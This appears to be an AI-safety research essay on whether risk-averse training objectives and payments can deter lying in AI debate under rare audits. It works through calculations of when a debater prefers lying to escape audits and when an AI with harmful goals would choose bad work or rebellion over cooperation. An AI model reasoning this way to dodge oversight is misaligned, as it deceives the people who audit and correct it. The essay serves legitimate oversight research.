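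Arguments that debate leads to honesty therefore don't automatically apply to risk-averse debaters. In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a debater the same average return, so if honesty guarantees a debater half the votes, no equilibrium gives it less. Other games can have equilibria with different returns, and some of these can be dishonest. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues define equilibrium as a point where neither debater can improve its expected payoff by changing its policy. Replacing the expected payoff with CVaR changes which policies meet that definition, so any proof that debaters are honest at equilibrium would have to be redone.

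With CVaR, there may be no equilibrium. In many games, the only equilibrium requires players to randomise. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, points out that players may be unwilling to do this if their preferences violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, as CVaR does. The axiom implies that a person who is indifferent between two options is equally happy with any random mixture of them.

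Suppose an opponent can call for an audit, which raises the opponent's reward if the debater lied and slightly lowers it otherwise. The debater gets 1 for an uncaught lie and −9 for a caught one. If the opponent calls for an audit 0.5% of the time, always lying and never lying both have a CVaR of 0 at α = 5%, but lying half the time has a CVaR of −0.45. The debater will therefore either always lie or never lie. If it always lies, the opponent should always call for an audit, and the debater should become honest. The opponent should then stop calling for audits, and the debater should lie again, so their strategies never settle.

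Exponential utility avoids this problem because a mixture scores exactly the average of its parts. The standard proof that an equilibrium exists therefore still applies, although the game is no longer zero-sum.

Audits matter for CVaR because they add a third possible return to winning and losing. With only those two, a higher chance of winning could never lower a debater's CVaR, so any ordinary equilibrium would remain an equilibrium. Crawford's original example of a game without an equilibrium also has three possible returns. Georgiou, Mavronicolas and Monien (2020), in *(In)Existence of Equilibria for 2-Players, 2-Values Games with Concave Valuations*, prove a related result for games with two possible outcomes. An equilibrium always exists if players consider a sure loss the worst possibility, but it can fail to exist if they consider some gamble even worse. An objective that subtracts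 a large multiple of the variance can rank a gamble below a sure loss.

These failures extend beyond contrived games. *When the Players Are Not Expectation Maximizers* (Fiat and Papadimitriou, 2010) shows that under a broad form of risk aversion, almost all games have no equilibrium in which players randomise. Deciding whether a particular game has an equilibrium can also be intractable. *The Complexity of Equilibria for Risk-Modeling Valuations* (Mavronicolas and Monien, 2015) proves that this problem is strongly NP-hard for two players who minimise their average cost plus a multiple of its variance or standard deviation. Georgiou and colleagues cite a similar hardness proof for CVaR.

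Some theorists respond by redefining equilibrium. Crawford proposes an "equilibrium in beliefs", in which a player need not randomise as long as the opponent is uncertain about what the player will do. Liu (2026), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players*, extends the standard definitions to players who revise their attitude to risk as they receive private information. Neither proposal shows that debaters trained by gradient steps would converge to such an equilibrium, or that they would be honest if they did.

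## Do risk-averse objectives work on language models?

Risk-averse training improves a language model's worst outputs, at least when a reward model or an automatic checker scores every output. Audited debates lack such complete scoring, because an uncaught lie receives at least as much reward as a good argument. No published experiment appears to have combined debate or random audits with CVaR or an exponential utility, and Wang and colleagues' audit experiments used an ordinary objective. The closest evidence comes from models trained on other tasks and from attempts to make models generally risk-averse. The figures for debaters below are again calculations, not experimental results.

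### Improving the worst outputs

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, applied CVaR to the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-J. One task was to complete film reviews so that they sounded positive, and two others were to continue possibly toxic text without adding toxicity. A classifier scored every completion. They began training on whole batches and gradually narrowed to the episodes with the worst returns, a schedule adapted from Greenberg and colleagues. On film reviews and one of the toxicity tasks, GPT-2 trained this way outscored GPT-2 trained on the average reward, particularly on the most negative and toxic prompts.

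Bad outputs were frequent in this experiment, and low scores came largely from difficult prompts. For a debater, the equivalent would be hard questions rather than caught lies. The results also depend on how good the classifier is. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved", which made the review incoherent but scored 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary model.

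In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input, so users can adjust its caution without retraining it. Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, which has only 70 million parameters. For comparison, they trained separate models with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at fixed risk levels from 10% to 90%. They had no baseline with ordinary training, but a risk level of 90% comes close because it leaves out only the best tenth of outputs. The table gives results on two tasks. Higher harmlessness scores are better, and toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the output is toxic.

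| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% | Toxicity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 46% | 40% |
| Fixed α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 29% | 9.4% |
| Fixed α = 50% | 5.75 | 9.10 | 17% | 8.3% |
| Fixed α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 10.5% | 8.6% |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 10.5% | 8.3% |

Training at a low risk level greatly improved the worst 20% of outputs without lowering the broader average. The figures for the third task, positive film reviews, appear to show a trade-off, but they are doubtful. Training at a risk level of 10% instead of 90% reportedly raised the average score of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 and lowered that of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. If the worst 20% average 0.29 and the worst 80% average 0.89, the outputs in between must average 1.09, but these scores are probabilities and cannot exceed 1.

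These bad outputs were also frequent. The reward model scored every response, and the smallest tail used in training was the worst tenth of responses to each prompt. With a 1% audit rate, caught lies would make up at most a tenth of such a tail, and uncaught lies would score among the best responses.

One part of the method could still be useful for debate. Liu and colleagues calculate CVaR separately for each prompt, so returns on hard questions are not ranked against returns on easy ones. At a 1% audit rate, a group of 16 dishonest arguments on one question would contain a caught lie only 15% of the time, too rarely to estimate the threshold return from the group alone. Liu and colleagues instead train a network to predict the threshold for each prompt and risk level, which in most cases worked better than picking out the worst samples directly.

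### When answers are only right or wrong

CVaR gives a debater no incentive to win when verdicts are win-or-lose. In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty with mathematics problems, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. They grouped questions into bundles of five and scored each bundle by its number of correct answers. Their objective gives extra weight to the worst 20% of bundle scores, normal weight to the next 60%, and none to the best 20%.

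They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 46.65% on six hard benchmarks. GRPO, the standard method that compares responses within a group, reached 40.41%, and an improved version called DAPO reached 43.87%. Part of the lead over DAPO comes from a total difference of three questions across two 30-question sets of competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, the lead averages 1.7 percentage points.

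Bundles of five raised the risk-averse objective's average on two easier benchmarks from 65.80% to 68.25%. Without bundling, the objective did slightly worse than GRPO, which averaged 66.55%. This fits the earlier calculation that a risk-averse objective learns little from scores with only two values.

Bundling could help a debater in the same way. Suppose a mostly honest debater wins half its debates, and training adds up the returns of five debates before applying CVaR at 5%. About 3% of bundles contain no wins and 19% contain at most one, so the threshold return is 1. Bundles without a win fall below this threshold, which gives the debater a reason to win. If 1% of debates are audited, a penalty above about 5.1 would deter an obfuscated argument that always wins, compared with 50 under ordinary training.

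But this objective again amounts to a larger penalty. For this debater, and for any penalty F of at least 4, it has the same average gradient as ordinary training with a penalty of 16(F − 2), so a penalty of 10 acts like one of 128. Bundling also makes the training signal less precise. All five arguments in a bundle share its score, so a penalty for one lie also discourages the four arguments grouped with it. Ren and colleagues give a similar reason why large bundles did worse, with bundles of ten averaging 66.65%.

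The tail in this experiment consisted of wrong answers to hard questions, which were common, and a program checked every answer. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a risk-averse objective affects skill, but not about whether it deters behavior that training rarely detects.

### Searching for rare failures

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) deals with bad outputs that really are rare. Ordinary training directly discourages a bad output only when the model writes it, so progress slows as bad outputs become less common. The paper's method, RePULSe, trains a second model to write the bad outputs that the first is still most likely to produce, then trains the first to make those outputs less likely.

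RePULSe's second model is meant to sample each output in proportion to its probability under the first model multiplied by exp(−βR), where R is the reward. Essakine and Vernade use the same distortion to describe exponential utility. Under the distorted distribution, the average gradient of the first model's log-probability is the gradient of ln E[exp(−βR)], so with perfect sampling RePULSe would maximise the average reward plus a multiple of the certainty equivalent. It is therefore the closest thing to a test of exponential utility on language models.

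In a small demonstration, the model DistilGPT2 completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability that it would write a word from a list of mostly swear words. PPO and a simpler policy gradient method, REINFORCE, reduced that probability quickly but then made little further progress. RePULSe reduced it much further and earned nearly the same average reward.

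They also trained models with 135 million and one billion parameters on 20,000 prompts. Half of RePULSe's samples went to its second model, so its first received half as many updates as under the other methods. RePULSe still gave a better trade-off between average return and the rate of very bad outputs, though for the 135-million-parameter model this was true only when that rate was low.

The comparison most relevant to audits is with two simpler methods, one that changed the reward so bad outputs counted more and one that looked for bad outputs among the first model's own samples. RePULSe beat both at low rates of bad outputs, which suggests that its advantage comes from finding failures rather than weighting them more heavily. The results may depend on the settings, since RePULSe fell well short of baselines that used the same number of samples when the penalty for straying from the original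 model was weaker and training took longer.

A reward model scored every sample in these experiments, so the bad outputs were rare but never hidden. A second model that searched for lies would need audits to learn which arguments were lies. It might still save audits once the debater had become mostly honest. If half of the second model's arguments were lies of the kind that the debater still tells, auditors could examine four lies by checking eight transcripts, instead of the 80 needed when 5% of arguments are dishonest. This application is a conjecture, though, and the second model would use up audits while it learned and might learn only the kinds of lies that auditors find easily.

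### Training models to value money less as they get more

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal by Thornley and MacAskill, instead recommends making the model itself risk-averse by training it to value each extra unit of money or computing power less than the last. The proposal uses the exponential utility described earlier, with the AI's own wealth in place of the training return. With β = 0.01 per dollar, an AI would prefer a 51% chance of receiving $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. If the AI turned out to have harmful goals, people could therefore pay it a small sum to cooperate instead of rebelling.

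The proposal is to make AIs risk-averse about real resources. A developer could more cheaply train an AI to be risk-averse about points in a score that the developer controls, but the AI might also care about something else and still take large risks to get it. The return in debate training is such a score, so a debater trained with CVaR or exponential utility could have the same weakness.

Developers can safely train only on small gambles, and the caution a model learns from them may not carry over to large ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, using hypothetical prizes of up to $100 for training and astronomically large ones for testing. Their test offers a "Cooperate" option with a good chance of a moderate payoff and a "Rebel" option with a smaller chance of a far larger one. Before training,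 the language model Qwen3-8B chose "Cooperate" in about 2% of the situations with astronomical stakes.

Training on worked examples of risk-averse choices raised the model's cooperation rate to about 70%, compared with 52% for training on pairs of better and worse answers and 39% for adding a risk-aversion signal to its internal activations. Similar effects appeared in four other models. The caution carried over at least partly to stakes 98 orders of magnitude larger. But the best versions still failed to cooperate about 30% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable safeguard.

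Some of this caution may depend on the format of the questions. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared those training methods with one that never showed the model a menu of numerical gambles. The researchers wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to respond to everyday decisions as if that description were in its prompt. They then changed the test, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task or asking the model to act through a software tool.

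The best version of this training led two Qwen models to make the target choice 90% and 95% of the time across four altered formats, compared with 46–57% for models trained on gambles. These figures come from the best of twelve versions, so they make the method look better than it is, and on two Gemma models training on gambles did as well or better. But when the test asked models to divide a budget freely instead of choosing from a menu, those trained on gambles often put all of it on the risky option.

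### Would it be enough to announce the audit rate?

A model with this disposition might be deterred by audits it has rarely experienced. Training needs at least four audited lies, but a model that understands an announcement such as "we check one debate in a hundred" could weigh the odds immediately. It is a conjecture that this would work in a debate. The gambling tests are somewhat encouraging, because they give the odds as numbers and the trained models respond to gambles they have never seen.

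But risk aversion alone would not make the model honest. Suppose a debater earns $100 for winning, an honest argument wins half the time, and a lie always wins unless an audit catches it. If the only punishment is losing the prize, lying is the safer choice at a 1% audit rate. A risk-neutral debater values the honest argument at $50 and the lie at $99. With β = 0.01, the values are $38 and $98, so the risk-averse debater prefers lying even more strongly.

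A fine on top of the lost prize changes this. The fine must exceed $4,900 to deter the risk-neutral debater, but only about $346 to deter the risk-averse one. Exponential utility has an upper limit, so a fine of about $461 would deter a lie even if success brought unlimited wealth and honesty brought nothing. At an audit rate of 0.1%, that fine rises only to about $691. These fines are affordable, but they work only if the model has that much money and cares about keeping it.

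Risk aversion also has to be moderate. Forethought warns that an AI with far too much of it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. A lie under rare audits resembles the theft because it succeeds almost every time. Training can make a model too risk-averse. One of the Gemma models that Dhoot and colleagues trained was too cautious on every question designed to test its degree of risk aversion.

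For the announcement to deter it, a debater must also recognise that its own argument is dishonest and that an auditor could prove it, whereas the risky option in the gambling tests is plainly a gamble. Dhoot and colleagues also found that risk-aversion training made all four of their models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later ones. If that preference carried over to penalties, a penalty imposed weeks after the debate might have little effect.

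The model may also not believe the announcement. Developers control nearly everything that a model reads, and Forethought points out that fake offers in tests could make models distrust real ones. For payments, it suggests building a record of publicly kept promises. Such a record would take longer to build for audits, because even if the announced rate of 1% were true, a model that saw the results of 100 debates would have a 37% chance of seeing no audit. The designer would therefore still have to carry out the announced audits, but could publish their results to every copy of the model instead of relying on each training batch to contain one.

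### The objection about work that is hard to check

Paying a risk-averse AI to cooperate works only if people can tell whether it has cooperated. On tasks such as AI alignment research, they often cannot tell good work from bad. An AI with harmful goals could then collect pay for poor or even dangerous work, and its risk aversion would not make it more useful.

Forethought replies that people can delay payment until they are able to judge the work, audit parts of it in depth, have another AI criticise it in a debate, or keep the AI unsure how well they can evaluate it. These methods do little to deter a risk-neutral AI, which would accept a high chance of getting caught for a small chance of taking over the world. A risk-averse AI values a takeover hardly more than a modest payment, so the payment can be enough to outweigh a chance of takeover. In the proposal's example, harmful work gives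 the AI a 50% chance of taking over, while good work gives it a 51% chance of payment and no chance of takeover. About $394 is enough to make it prefer the good work, or about $633 if the payment comes five years later.

A risk-averse AI might also avoid bold work that its employer wants. Forethought compares this with hedge funds, which pay cautious traders in a way that encourages them to take risks with the fund's money. The designer could pay a debater with β = 0.01 nothing for a defeat, $36 for half the judge's votes and $92 for all of them. The debater would then be almost indifferent between a certain half of the votes and an even chance of all or none, as a risk-neutral debater would be. The designer would have to leave the fines unadjusted, because compensating the debater for its dislike of them would cancel the extra deterrence.

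The reply about hard-to-check work is weakest when very rare audits are the only check. The proposal requires that good work be more likely to bring payment than bad work is to bring either payment or a successful rebellion. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90% chance that people will pay as promised. With 1% audits, good work is paid 90% of the time and bad work 89.1% of the time. If bad work also adds a one-percentage-point chance of a successful rebellion in cases where the AI would not have been paid, bad work becomes the better choice for the AI, and no increase in the payment can change that.

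With a 20% audit rate, the AI is paid for bad work only 72% of the time, which leaves a margin of 18 points. Delayed judgement or a strong opposing debater could widen the margin without more audits, if either exposed bad work that the auditors had missed. A fine on money that the AI already holds could also widen it, since exponential utility has no lower limit, but the AI would first need to hold several hundred dollars.
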